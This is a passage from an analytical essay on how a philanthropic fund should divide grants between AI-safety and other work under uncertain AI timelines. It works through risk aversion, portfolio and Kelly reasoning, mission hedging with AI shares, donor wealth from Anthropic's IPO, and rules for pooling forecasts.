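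If DiGiovanni is right, timeline buckets don't help. Even if the fund knew exactly when AI would arrive, it couldn't say whether AI work or pandemic work does more good, because the doubt extends to what the grants achieve. Mogensen similarly notes that we lack good evidence that efforts to reduce the dangers of AI and synthetic biology achieve their ultimate aims. A bucket for the long-timeline camp protects pandemic work against a bad forecast, but the fund still wouldn't know whether that work helps. A sceptic who argues for buckets from imprecise credences therefore has to trust the estimates of what grants achieve and doubt only the date.

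Even that narrower doubt often leaves the decision unchanged. With constant returns, an averaging fund favours AI work whenever the probability of the short world exceeds 2 in 11, or about 18%. A sceptic can therefore refuse to choose between 30% and 70%, and the fund will still spend its money the same way. Someone who expects AI to take decades may confidently put the probability below 18%, and someone who shares Kokotajlo's view will put it above. Erdil's range of 10–20% includes the threshold, so a fund that shared his view would struggle to say which side it was on, but it would also be choosing between two budgets of nearly equal expected value.

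## Does aversion to risk justify spreading money across timelines?

A funder can give the short world a 50% chance and still dislike the gamble that averaging recommends. In the running example with constant returns, splitting the money into two equal buckets does less good on average than spending it all on AI but more good if AI takes decades, which is a trade many people would accept.

"Risk aversion" can mean three things here, and they can lead to opposite budgets. A fund might think that extra good matters less when there is already a lot of it. It might give bad outcomes more weight than their probability justifies. Or it might dislike the chance that its own money achieves nothing.

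### Valuing extra good less

Suppose the fund values an outcome at the natural logarithm of the good it produces, so that going from 100 to 200 million units matters as much as going from 500 to 1,000 million. Unlike with diminishing returns, each dollar still buys as much good as the last, but the fund cares less about the result. If x is the share of the budget that goes to AI work, the fund maximises

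0.5 × ln(1 + 9x) + 0.5 × ln(4 − 2x)

The peak comes where 9/(1 + 9x) = 2/(4 − 2x), which gives x = 34/36, or about 94%, so only $6 million moves to other work. A fund with a milder form of risk aversion, which values an outcome at the square root of the good, would still put everything into AI work. A much more cautious fund, which values an outcome at minus one divided by the good, would put 57% into AI work.

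These splits assume that only the good done by the fund itself counts. If other people's efforts add at least 29 million units in both worlds, the fund with logarithmic values goes back to spending everything on AI work. For the more cautious fund, the threshold is about 513 million. A fund that cares about the total good in the world should also count what everyone else does, and since its $100 million is small by comparison, it has little reason to hedge.

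### Giving the worse outcome more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a different rule, risk-weighted expected utility. For a choice with two possible outcomes, its value is

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The risk function r turns that probability into a weight. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected value. A cautious person gives the gain less weight, for instance by squaring the probability. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of an even bet that loses 100 or wins 200. The bet gains 50 on average, but with p squared it is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so a person with that attitude turns it down.

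In the running example, an all-AI budget yields 2 units per dollar in the worse case and 8 more in the better one. With p squared, that budget is worth 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 4 units per dollar, or 400 million in total. Spending 27% on AI work guarantees 345 million units in either case, so the cautious fund still spends everything on AI work. With p cubed, the all-AI budget is worth 2 + 0.125 × 8 = 3 units per dollar, or 300 million, so the fund switches to the 27% split.

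There is nothing in between. When AI work gets more than 3/11 of the money, the short world has the better outcome, and each dollar of the budget is worth

(4 − 2x) + r(0.5) × (11x − 3)

Raising x lowers the worse outcome by 2 units and adds 11 × r(0.5) through the gain. If r(0.5) is above 2/11, or about 0.18, the fund puts all its money into AI work. If it is below 2/11, the fund cuts AI work to 27%, where the two worlds do equally well. For r(p) = p^k, the switch comes at k = 2.46. A fund with this rule would choose 50% or 70% only by chance, and only if r(0.5) were exactly 2/11.

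Few people may be that cautious. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is reasonable but close to the limit. That weighting implies r(0.5) = 1/6, or 0.167, which is only just low enough to move the fund to the 27% split.

The rule also doesn't stop small changes in a forecast from moving most of the budget. The table shows which budget the fund chooses at each credence in the short world.

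| Risk function | All to other work | 27% to AI work | All to AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (expected value) | Below 18% | Never | Above 18% |
| p squared | Below 9.5% | 9.5% to 43% | Above 43% |
| p cubed | Below 6.5% | 6.5% to 57% | Above 57% |

With p squared, a fund that raises its credence from 42% to 44% would move $73 million. With p cubed, the fund would choose the 27% split at both Erdil's credence of 15% and Kokotajlo's 55%, but at 58% it would put everything into AI work.

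Risk aversion supports a more even split when each kind of work is useless in the other's world. In Buchak (2023), *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, the case for dividing money is strongest when one charity succeeds only if the other fails. Suppose AI work yields 6 units per dollar in the short world and nothing in the long one, while a vaccine programme yields nothing in the short world and 5 in the long one. A fund that is even slightly cautious, with r(0.5) below 5/11, would put 45% into AI work and 55% into vaccines, which guarantees 2.7 units per dollar. Greater caution doesn't change this split, which depends only on the yields.

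Buchak also describes cases where a cautious donor should not divide the money, such as when other donors have already backed one side heavily. Suppose, as before, that other donors spend $250 million on AI work and $50 million on other work. If returns are constant and the fund counts everyone's money together, a fund with the risk function p cubed gives its whole $100 million to other work, which hedges the combined budget.

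The article treats aversion to ambiguity, or unknown odds, separately from aversion to risk. A donor with a range of probabilities can take a weighted average of an option's highest and lowest expected values, giving the lowest more weight if they dislike ambiguity. If the fund's credence in the short world runs from 10% to 90%, it still puts everything into AI work unless it is extremely pessimistic and gives the highest value less than about 10% of the weight.

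### Which world is worse?

So far, the short world has counted as the better outcome because the fund achieves more there. But if AI arrives early, humanity might be unprepared, and the world as a whole might be much worse off even if the fund does a lot of good. Buchak's rule would then put the extra weight on the short world.

With p squared, the short world gets a weight of 0.75 and the long world 0.25. AI work is then worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 units per dollar, and other work is worth 1.75. With p cubed, the values are 9 and 1.4. In both cases the fund puts everything into AI work, which leads by a wider margin than it would for a risk-neutral fund. With the diminishing returns used earlier, AI work's share rises from 71% to 82% with p squared and to 87% with p cubed. If the long world were the worse one, the share would instead fall from 71% to 55% with p squared and to 45% with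 p cubed. Risk aversion can therefore raise or lower spending on AI work, depending on which world the fund thinks is worse.

Buchak uses a similar argument to show that caution can favour work on existential risk. Suppose a disaster is worth −100, an ordinary future 0 and a wonderful future 100. One programme lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, another raises the chance of the wonderful future by one point, and a third makes the ordinary future slightly better. Each adds 1 unit of expected value. If the disaster and the wonderful future each have a 10% chance, then under the p-squared weighting, lowering the chance of disaster is worth 1.81, improving the ordinary future is worth 1.00, and raising the chance of the wonderful future is worth 0.21. A donor who also dislikes unknown odds has a reason to prefer improving the ordinary future, so the ranking depends on whether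 the donor's dislike of risk or of unknown odds is stronger.

That argument assumes that extinction is the worst thing that could happen. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, instead includes a future in which billions of people suffer for a billion years. Pettigrew's model has four possible futures:

| Future | Value in very happy life-years | Probability |
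|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to prevent extinction lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. It adds about a billion happy life-years in expectation, because the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. But with r(p) = p^1.5, the happy future's weight falls to about 1 in 32 million, while the miserable future's weight rises to about 1 in 7 million. Under this rule, making both more likely does more harm than good, so hastening extinction ranks above preventing it.

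This result requires less caution than p squared, which left the all-AI budget unchanged. Someone with Pettigrew's risk function would prefer a guaranteed 36 units to an even chance of 100, but not a guaranteed 35. Pettigrew does not advise anyone to act on the result and admits to not knowing what to conclude from it. Many readers will take it as a reason to reject the rule or the way the model adds up happiness. The result can also reverse if the long happy future is worth more than 2.5 times as much as the model assumes, or if the donation also makes the future more likely to be good if humanity survives. Much AI work aims to improve the future in that way, so the model's result about preventing extinction alone doesn't settle what a cautious fund should think of AI work.

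### Wanting one's own money to make a difference

Many donors worry more about wasting their gift than about the state of the world. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe a donor choosing between two health charities, each with a 50% chance of doing no good. If the chances are independent, splitting the gift lowers the chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%. The same attitude favours health charities over preventing extinction, because a small gift to prevent extinction will almost certainly change nothing.

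Laura Duffy compared these attitudes in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023) by modeling two projects that reduce existential risk. The riskier one does more good on average but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Duffy ran each model twice, once assuming that the benefits last 100 to 1,000 years and once assuming 10,000 to 100,000 years. The table gives results for the longer period. A score of 5 means at least 100,000 units of good per $1,000, a score of 1 means at least 10, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column.

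| Project | Risk-neutral | Extra weight on the worst states of the world | Moderate aversion to making no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential-risk project | 5 | 4 | −5 |
| Safer existential-risk project | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Existential-risk work still ranks highest for a donor who fears the worst states of the world, but it ranks lowest for one who fears making no difference. Even a mild fear of making no difference would lead a donor to reject every existential-risk project in the study. Such a donor would need at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up a certain rescue of 10, while a risk-neutral donor would need 1%. If the more cautious donor's attitude is modeled by raising each probability p to a power, the exponent is only about 1.3.

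In the last column, a project counts as making a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe. When Duffy instead gave credit for lowering the probability of one, the safer project kept its score of 4 even with strong aversion to ambiguity, while the riskier one became worse than nothing. With the shorter period, the risk-neutral scores fall to 3 and 2, close to those of the hen campaigns. Rethink Priorities presents the figures as conditional on guesses like these. The models also leave out diminishing returns, so they apply only to small gifts.

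The study doesn't compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war, but it suggests a problem with using this attitude to defend timeline buckets. Like AI work, a vaccine factory prevents nothing in most possible futures, even if AI takes decades. A fund that badly wants to be sure of making a difference would tend to choose malaria nets over either one. It might even do nothing, since, as *Better difference-making views* argues, nearly every intervention could backfire.

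Greaves and colleagues argue that the attitude also conflicts with wanting the world to be better. In one of their examples, a coin toss will leave the world with 10 units of good on heads and none on tails. A donor can add 10 units either way, which leaves the world with 20 or 10. Or the donor can add nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, which leaves it with 10 or slightly more than 20. The second option is better for the world because it has the same chance of ending at 10 and its better outcome is slightly higher. A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference may still choose the first.

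Risk aversion can also lead several donors to a worse result than they could have reached together. In another example, two donors can each save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or each back a risky project that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the risky projects will succeed. If both donors choose the safe option, they save four lives and cause two small harms. If both take the risk, they save the same number of lives without causing any harm, although one of them will have achieved nothing. Funders with different timelines are in a similar position, which supports Ord's view that no single organisation has to cover every plausible date.

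Donors often split gifts for reasons unrelated to risk. In an experiment by Clair Null, 200 donors could give to several development charities with similar missions but different matching rates. Most gave to more than one, and together the donors missed out on matching funds worth 25% of their gifts. About two thirds of those who split their gifts did so for the personal satisfaction of giving, and the rest apparently did so to reduce risk.

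### Taking risks on other people's behalf

Risk aversion can lead an altruist to leave the people they want to help worse off. Suppose two strangers are in danger. One project has a 60% chance of saving both and otherwise saves neither. Another is certain to save exactly one, chosen by a fair coin flip. Each stranger has a 60% chance of survival under the first project and 50% under the second, so both prefer the first, whatever their attitude to risk. A risk-averse fund that weights a probability p of saving lives by p squared values the first project at 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 lives and the second at 1, so it chooses the second, even though both strangers prefer the first.

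The same can happen in the running example. Suppose each unit is a life, and the fund saves people at random from the same two billion in either world. The all-AI budget gives each person a 30% chance of rescue on average, while the split that guarantees 345 million lives gives each about 17%, so everyone would want the fund to gamble on the all-AI budget. Snowden (2019) similarly argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that donors should reject risk aversion when choosing between gambles with other people's welfare, even if people may reasonably be cautious for themselves.

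Buchak thinks that choosing for others calls for more caution. Mogensen describes Buchak's example of an acquaintance who has either a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave moderate pain at worst. Buchak says that if you don't know how the person feels about risk, you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Pettigrew gives the example of a mountaineer leading a roped group in which three of the eight climbers would rather turn back. He argues that the leader should turn back because a fall would badly injure them all and the more cautious climbers' wishes should count for more.

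But in these cases caution protects people from risks they might refuse to take themselves. Mogensen points out that caution about total welfare does not do this. Suppose two people can each keep 5 units of welfare, or let a coin decide which of them gets 11 and which gets nothing. If each squares the probability of winning, they value the coin toss at only 2.75 and would refuse it. But the total is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so a fund that is cautious only about the total would toss the coin anyway. To respect people's attitudes to risk, the fund would first have to work out what the gamble is worth to each person. Mogensen doubts that this is possible for future people, who are most of the people existential-risk funders hope to help, because they have no level of welfare in the outcomes where they never exist.

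Defenders of caution can point out that risk neutrality has problems too. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. The prize is two lives if the first tails comes on the first toss, four if it comes on the second, eight on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A risk-neutral altruist should therefore give up any finite number of lives for one play, which seems absurd. Using the logarithm of the number of lives as the measure of value removes the problem for these prizes, but it returns if the prizes grow fast enough.

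Rethink Priorities finds none of the arguments for these theories decisive and plans to calculate risk-weighted values alongside expected ones. But the St Petersburg objection has little force in the running example's choice between AI work and other work, because the fund isn't betting on a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

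## How far does the comparison with a financial portfolio hold?

People who want a fund to prepare for both early and late AI often compare it to an investor, who would be foolish to put all their savings into one company. The economist Harry Markowitz turned that advice into a theory in 1952. In this theory, an investor judges a portfolio by its mean return and its variance, which measures how far the actual return tends to fall from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the same spread in ordinary units. The investor chooses the portfolio with the highest value of

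mean − (λ/2) × variance

where λ is larger for people who dislike risk more. How much risk an asset adds depends on how it moves with the others, so two volatile shares can make a steady pair if one rises whenever the other falls.

According to *pragmatic bayesian diversification of giving*, grants rarely offset one another like this, because most of them succeed or fail independently. But in the running example, the timing of AI's arrival affects AI work and other work in opposite directions.

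### Removing the variance

AI work yields 10 units per dollar in the short world and 2 in the long one, so its mean is 6 and its standard deviation is 4. Other work yields 1 and 4, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The two are perfectly negatively correlated. If x is the share of the budget that goes to AI work, each dollar of the budget has

mean = 2.5 + 3.5x

standard deviation = |4x − 1.5(1 − x)| = |5.5x − 1.5|

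The standard deviation is zero when x = 1.5/5.5, or about 27%. This is the split that the worst-case rules chose earlier.

| Share for AI work | Mean (million units) | Standard deviation (million units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 150 |
| 27% | 345 | 0 |
| 50% | 425 | 125 |
| 100% | 600 | 400 |

To be certain of its result, the fund must give up 255 million expected units, or 42% of what it could achieve by spending everything on AI work. When AI work receives less than 27% of spending, increasing its share both raises the mean and reduces the spread, so a Markowitz investor would choose at least 27%. How far above that to go depends on λ.

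Equal buckets are the best split if λ is about 0.51. But a fund with that λ would value the all-AI budget at 6 − 0.255 × 16, or about 1.9 units per dollar, even though that budget always yields at least 2. The fund would therefore give it up for a guaranteed return below that minimum. The formula fails here because it penalises unexpectedly good results as much as bad ones. This does little harm when returns are small and roughly symmetrical, as they often are for ordinary shares over a month, but the yields of AI work differ fivefold.

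The perfect correlation also comes from assuming only two worlds. Real grants can fail for many other reasons, and a fund can protect against those failures by making more grants. Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, calculates that if 4% of risky grants are big successes, a donor who makes five has an 82% chance of having no big successes. With a hundred grants, the chance falls below 2%. But if a hundred AI grants all need AI to arrive soon, a late arrival would still undermine all of them.

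### Why losses hurt an investor more

Investors accept lower average returns for safety because losing money usually hurts them more than gaining the same amount helps. If someone with $100,000 values wealth by its logarithm, losing $50,000 hurts about 1.7 times as much as gaining $50,000 helps. Someone who loses everything may also be unable to pay the rent or invest again.

Karnofsky argued in 2016 that achieving nothing is disappointing for a philanthropic fund but has no extra consequences like those of bankruptcy, so a fund can accept that risk in return for a good enough chance of achieving a great deal. Coefficient Giving still holds that there is "no philanthropic equivalent to going bankrupt" and that philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors. Its main reason for diversifying anyway is disagreement about values, a reason that doesn't apply to AI timelines. A fund that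 doesn't know when AI will arrive is in much the same position as an investor who doesn't know which company will do well, except that being wrong would do the fund less harm.

The example's yields already account for extinction, which is a kind of ruin, because a unit of yield can be a small reduction in existential risk. However, the charities that a fund supports can go bankrupt. Lewars warns that a grant the donor can't renew the next year is often worse than no grant. This is a good reason to keep enough money for existing grantees, but a fund could do that even if all its spending went to AI work.

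### One fund among many

An investor's portfolio may be everything the investor owns, but a fund's grants add to what other donors spend. Suppose again that other donors spend $250 million on AI work and $50 million on other work. With constant returns, the good they do has a standard deviation of 4 × 250 − 1.5 × 50 = 925 million units. If the fund puts $27 million into AI work and $73 million into other work, its own result is certain, but the standard deviation of the total is still 925 million. If it puts all $100 million into other work, its own result becomes uncertain, but the total's standard deviation falls to 775 million. A fund that wants to reduce risk for the world should therefore consider the spread of the total and ignore the spread of its own results.

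Small donors sometimes conclude that they can ignore risk because their gifts are too small to cause diminishing returns. Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, and Trammell (2023), in *Against much financial risk tolerance*, both find a flaw in applying this argument to investments. Donors hold similar assets, so when one loses money, the others usually do too. Each remaining dollar then does more good because less money is available to give.

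For example, suppose a cause receives $100 million a year from donors who hold shares, and the shares are equally likely to double or halve. The cause will then receive $200 million or $50 million. If doubling a cause's budget halves the value of the next dollar, a dollar is worth four times as much after a crash as after a boom. A small donor with $1 million in shares ends up with $2 million or $500,000, an average gain of 25%. But the donor would do 25% more good on average by holding cash, because they would have more to give after a crash, when each dollar does more good.

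The result depends on how fast returns diminish. An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, told Trammell the organisation had estimated that, for GiveWell's top charities, each 10% rise in annual spending made the next dollar about 3.8% less effective. At that rate, the donor in the example would do about 6% more good with shares than with cash. Trammell agreed that the variety of good opportunities might reverse the conclusion, but did not think it clearly outweighed the arguments for caution.

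An ordinary investor can buy twice as many shares without making each one less profitable, but a fund that doubles its AI grants has to fund weaker projects. The investor can also sell when the news changes, whereas a fund that learns in 2028 that advanced AI is decades away can't sell its 2027 grants to someone who still expects it soon. Grants also have no market price to show when they are failing, and Lewars thinks this is partly why donors often keep supporting failed projects.

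### Repeated bets

Gamblers have another rule for dividing money, the Kelly rule, and it can look like an argument for buckets. Suppose someone can repeatedly stake part of their money on a bet that has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. If they stake a fraction f each time, their money grows fastest in the long run when f maximises

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

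The maximum is at f = 0.2, so the gambler stakes 20% of their money each round, as in the example in *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*. With the red and black balls from earlier, this is equivalent to betting 60% of their money on red and 40% on black, since both methods leave the gambler with 120% of their money if red comes up and 80% if black does. Someone who has to stake all their money every round should therefore match their bets to the probabilities, as a fund with proportional buckets does.

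After ten rounds, a gambler who follows the Kelly rule has on average 1.48 times the starting sum, and typically 1.22 times. A gambler who stakes everything each time ends with an average of 6.2 times the starting sum, but only because of a 0.6% chance of winning all ten rounds and multiplying the money by 1,024, and otherwise loses everything. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* objects to a common defence of the rule because the strategy with the fastest long-run growth doesn't produce the highest average wealth. Garrett, in *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?*, had expected the rule to apply to games with a fixed number of rounds, but concluded that a player who values every dollar equally should always stake as much as possible.

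A fund that chooses grants under uncertainty about AI's arrival has even less reason to follow the rule. Transformative AI arrives only once, and a successful grant doesn't return money for the fund to reinvest. If the fund still valued the good it does logarithmically, it would put 94% into AI work, as the previous section calculated. The shares would match the probabilities only if each kind of work achieved nothing in the scenario the other is meant for.

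The Kelly rule fits a fund's endowment better, because an endowment reinvests its returns. But Christiano would apply the rule to the combined investments of everyone who supports a cause, so a single donor to a popular cause might hold quite risky assets to balance the caution of the others.

### Being richer when money does more good

Funds can also use their investments to prepare for early AI. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) models a foundation that invests its endowment, then spends it after an unpredictable event has changed both its returns and the problem it fights. If a company's profits rise as the problem worsens, the foundation can buy that company's shares so that it has more money when the problem is worse. Roth Tran calls this mission hedging. A foundation that fights lung cancer, for instance, might hold more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor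 would.

The strategy makes sense only if a dollar does more good when the problem is worse. That is true of an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed percentage of smokers to quit, because the same spending helps more people when there are more smokers. In Roth Tran's model, shifting a dollar from asset k to asset j changes the expected value of the foundation's work by

Cov(U, rj − rk) + E(U) × E(rj − rk)

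where U is the value of an extra dollar to spend and r is an asset's return. The first term is the benefit of having money when it is most useful, and the second is the gain or loss from a different average return.

In the running example, suppose the fund invests its $100 million for a year, then learns which world it is in and spends everything on the better kind of work for that world. A dollar is worth 10 units in the short world and 4 in the long one. Suppose also that bonds keep their value, while AI shares are equally likely to gain or lose half their value.

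| Investment | Average spending in the short world | Average spending in the long world | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $100m on AI work | $100m on other work | 700m units |
| AI shares that rise only in the short world | $150m on AI work | $50m on other work | 850m units |
| AI shares with a 0.3 correlation with the short world | $115m on AI work | $85m on other work | 745m units |

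A perfect hedge adds 150 million units, even if the fund gets no better at forecasting AI's arrival. The fund would still benefit if the shares returned, on average, up to 21 percentage points less than bonds. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain shrinks to 45 million units, and the fund benefits only if the shares' average return is no more than about 6 points below that of bonds.

That lower correlation comes from *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (Dickens 2022), which estimates that a simple basket of AI shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress. From 2008 to 2021, AI test scores had a correlation of 0.17 with an index of semiconductor shares and 0.15 with the whole American stock market. Dickens found that mission hedging usually did less good than a well-diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. At the time, investors could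 mostly buy into AI research only through companies such as Google, where it was a small part of the business. Shares in a company that earns its money mainly from AI should follow AI progress more closely, so the old estimate may be too low.

The cost of the hedge is harder to estimate. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models ordinary investors who buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking their income. With a 1% chance per period of a sudden leap in AI, they pay roughly twice as much for each dollar of dividends from AI companies as from others. AI agents wrote the model from Chen's outline, and Chen found minor mathematical errors in it, so the figure is only illustrative. But if other people already want the same insurance, a fund will have to pay for it. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson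 take nearly the opposite view, that the market underestimates transformative AI. They think donors who take it seriously can plausibly expect their investments to grow 10 to 100 times. That would be a reason to buy AI shares even if extra money were no more useful in a world where advanced AI arrives soon, so it is separate from the argument for hedging.

*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* raises the possibility that AI companies' shares would lose most of their value if AI went badly, which is when donations may be needed most. The post also mentions the counterargument that a crash would more likely mean AI had disappointed, which is what the example assumes. If early AI instead caused a financial collapse before it transformed the world, a fund with AI shares would have less money for AI safety than one with bonds.

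Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that mission hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". A foundation might dislike profiting from what it opposes, or might lose donors by doing so. A large enough investment in an AI company could also help the company raise money and so speed up the development the foundation is concerned about.

### Donors who already own AI shares

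Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three large charitable commitments whose value depends on the share price. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, employees have pledged some of theirs, and Anthropic matches those pledges. Together, these commitments were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and $144 billion a few days later at $87.64. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above their $83 offer price, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026). At that price, the same commitments would be worth nearly $200 billion.

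The seven founders have also pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, though they can revoke the pledges. The Public Benefit Fund's value could rise faster than the share price, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by half from a set baseline, reportedly the offer price. If the board does so the first time, a 50% rise in the share price would increase the fund's value by 110%.

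These donors therefore already have a mission hedge, which changes what other funds should hold. Suppose returns are logarithmic and everybody waits to learn which world they are in, then divides the money well. The yields add up to 11 in the short world and 6 in the long one, so donors should want the money available in the two worlds to be in that ratio. A fund on its own would put 59% of its endowment into AI shares and spend $129 million in the short world and $71 million in the long one.

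If there are other donors with $300 million, all in AI shares, they will have $450 million in the short world and $150 million in the long one. To bring the combined money closest to the best ratio, the fund should have $68 million in the short world and $132 million in the long one. It should aim to have more money if AI comes late, because the other donors will then have less. In practice, that might mean owning no AI shares, or buying assets that do well when AI progress is slower than expected.

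Lewars similarly advises people with AI wealth to diversify it and take more risk with their grants. Many do the reverse, keeping their wealth in one company and giving only to charities with extensive evidence. If AI shares crash, much of the effective altruism movement's funding will disappear at once, and donors who diversified will be able to do unusually valuable work. For funders planning around AI timelines, this risk matters most to pandemic and nuclear programmes, which would have decades of work ahead if advanced AI arrives late but might lose their donors in a crash.

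However, much of the new money may go elsewhere. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities in fields from global health to animal welfare hope for a share, and that the new donors' priorities are still uncertain. A fund should count only the part likely to reach the causes it supports.

Expected future giving also affects how much to spend now. Forethought's discussion makes a case for saving most philanthropic money until AI is rapidly improving itself, when donors could hire many AI workers. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give about 5% of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. She argues for 30–50%. Other donors who expect transformative AI mostly own AI shares too, so their money will grow along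 with the saver's. In Carol N's example, a donor with $1 billion could supply half of this year's funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the $10 billion will be about 1% of annual funding of a trillion dollars.

The new money may also come too late if advanced AI arrives early. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. According to Canelakes, the founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell some of theirs, and the Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for making grants. If AI companies automate their research in 2027, as Kokotajlo expects, these donors could become very rich on paper while AI safety groups still depend on funders who have cash.

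## Should disagreeing forecasters be averaged, or should their camps bargain?

A fund needs a single forecast before it can average over arrival dates, but its advisers will usually give it several. Statisticians call combining them pooling. Suppose the fund trusts two advisers equally, and one puts the chance of the short world at 60% while the other puts it at 1%. The simplest pooling rule is to take the linear average, which is 30.5%.

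The main alternative uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 60% chance is odds of 60/40, or 1.5, and a 1% chance is odds of 1/99, or about 0.0101. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the pooled odds are

√(1.5 × 0.0101) = 0.123

and the pooled probability is 0.123/1.123, or 11%.

The two results fall on opposite sides of the running example's 18% threshold. With constant returns, a fund that uses the linear average therefore gives all $100 million to AI work, while a fund that uses the geometric mean gives it all to other work. With logarithmic returns, AI work gets 59% of the money under the linear average and 44% under the geometric mean.

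The choice of pooling rule matters this much because one adviser is nearly certain. With less extreme forecasts, such as Erdil's 15% and Kokotajlo's 55%, the linear average is 35% and the geometric mean is 32%. Both are well above the threshold, and with logarithmic returns the resulting budgets differ by only $2 million.

### What each rule is good for

*Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses someone who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If one of the experts has the right model, and each is equally likely to be that one, the probability has to be the average of the two, 5.5%. The geometric mean would give 3.2%. The linear average also suits funders, because expected value is linear in probability. AI work is worth 6.8 units per dollar under a 60% forecast and 2.08 under a 1% forecast. The average of those values is 4.44, which is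 also what the work is worth at 30.5%, the average of the two forecasts.

The geometric mean is much more sensitive than the linear average to forecasts near zero. If the sceptical adviser said 0.1% instead of 1%, the linear average would barely move, but the geometric mean would fall from 11% to 3.7%. This is an advantage if the adviser has evidence for the lower figure, since moving from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 requires strong evidence. It is dangerous if the adviser is just overconfident, and an adviser who said 0% would bring the pooled chance to zero whatever anyone else thought. Few people would sleep in a house that one surveyor gave a 50% chance of collapsing that night, even if another put the chance at one in ten trillion, yet the geometric mean of the two forecasts is only about one in three million.

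The best theoretical argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether the fund combines the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both advisers see a result that is twice as likely in the short world as in the long one. Each doubles their odds, so 60% becomes 75% and 1% becomes about 2%. The geometric mean of the new forecasts is 20%, the same figure the fund would reach by doubling the odds of its old 11%. The linear average gives 38% if the fund averages the updated forecasts, but 47% if it updates the old average of 30.5%. The linear average becomes consistent if the fund also gives more weight to whichever adviser better predicted the evidence.

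Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, compare pooling with Bayesian updating, which treats other people's opinions as evidence. When everyone starts from the same prior probabilities, linear pooling can match the Bayesian answer only in trivial cases, while geometric pooling can match it under certain assumptions.

The geometric mean also has a good record. Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 1,300 people's forecasts for 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat the linear average and the median. On about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.138 for the linear average. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. But these tests measure accuracy over many questions that resolved fairly soon.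 A fund has one question about AI, and it cares about the good its money does, which a Brier score doesn't measure.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), conclude that no single rule works for every occasion. Sometimes no kind of average works. Suppose a dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. Ann and Ben each look at their own card and say that the third player, Cat, has a 50% chance of winning. Either of them would have said 0% if they held the king, so Cat must have it. Her chance of winning is 100%, but any average of the two forecasts is 50%. Before pooling forecasts, a fund should ask whether its advisers know different things and, if they do, get them to talk.

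Averaging the wrong quantity can do more damage than choosing the wrong kind of average. Suppose one adviser thinks AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year and the other thinks 1%. Their expected waits are 10 years and 100 years. Averaging the yearly chances gives 5.5%, which implies a wait of 18 years, and the geometric mean implies 31. But if each adviser is equally likely to be right, the expected wait is the average of 10 and 100, or 55 years. The value of the vaccine factories depends on the wait, so the fund should calculate that value under each adviser's whole forecast and then average the results.

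### One broad forecast

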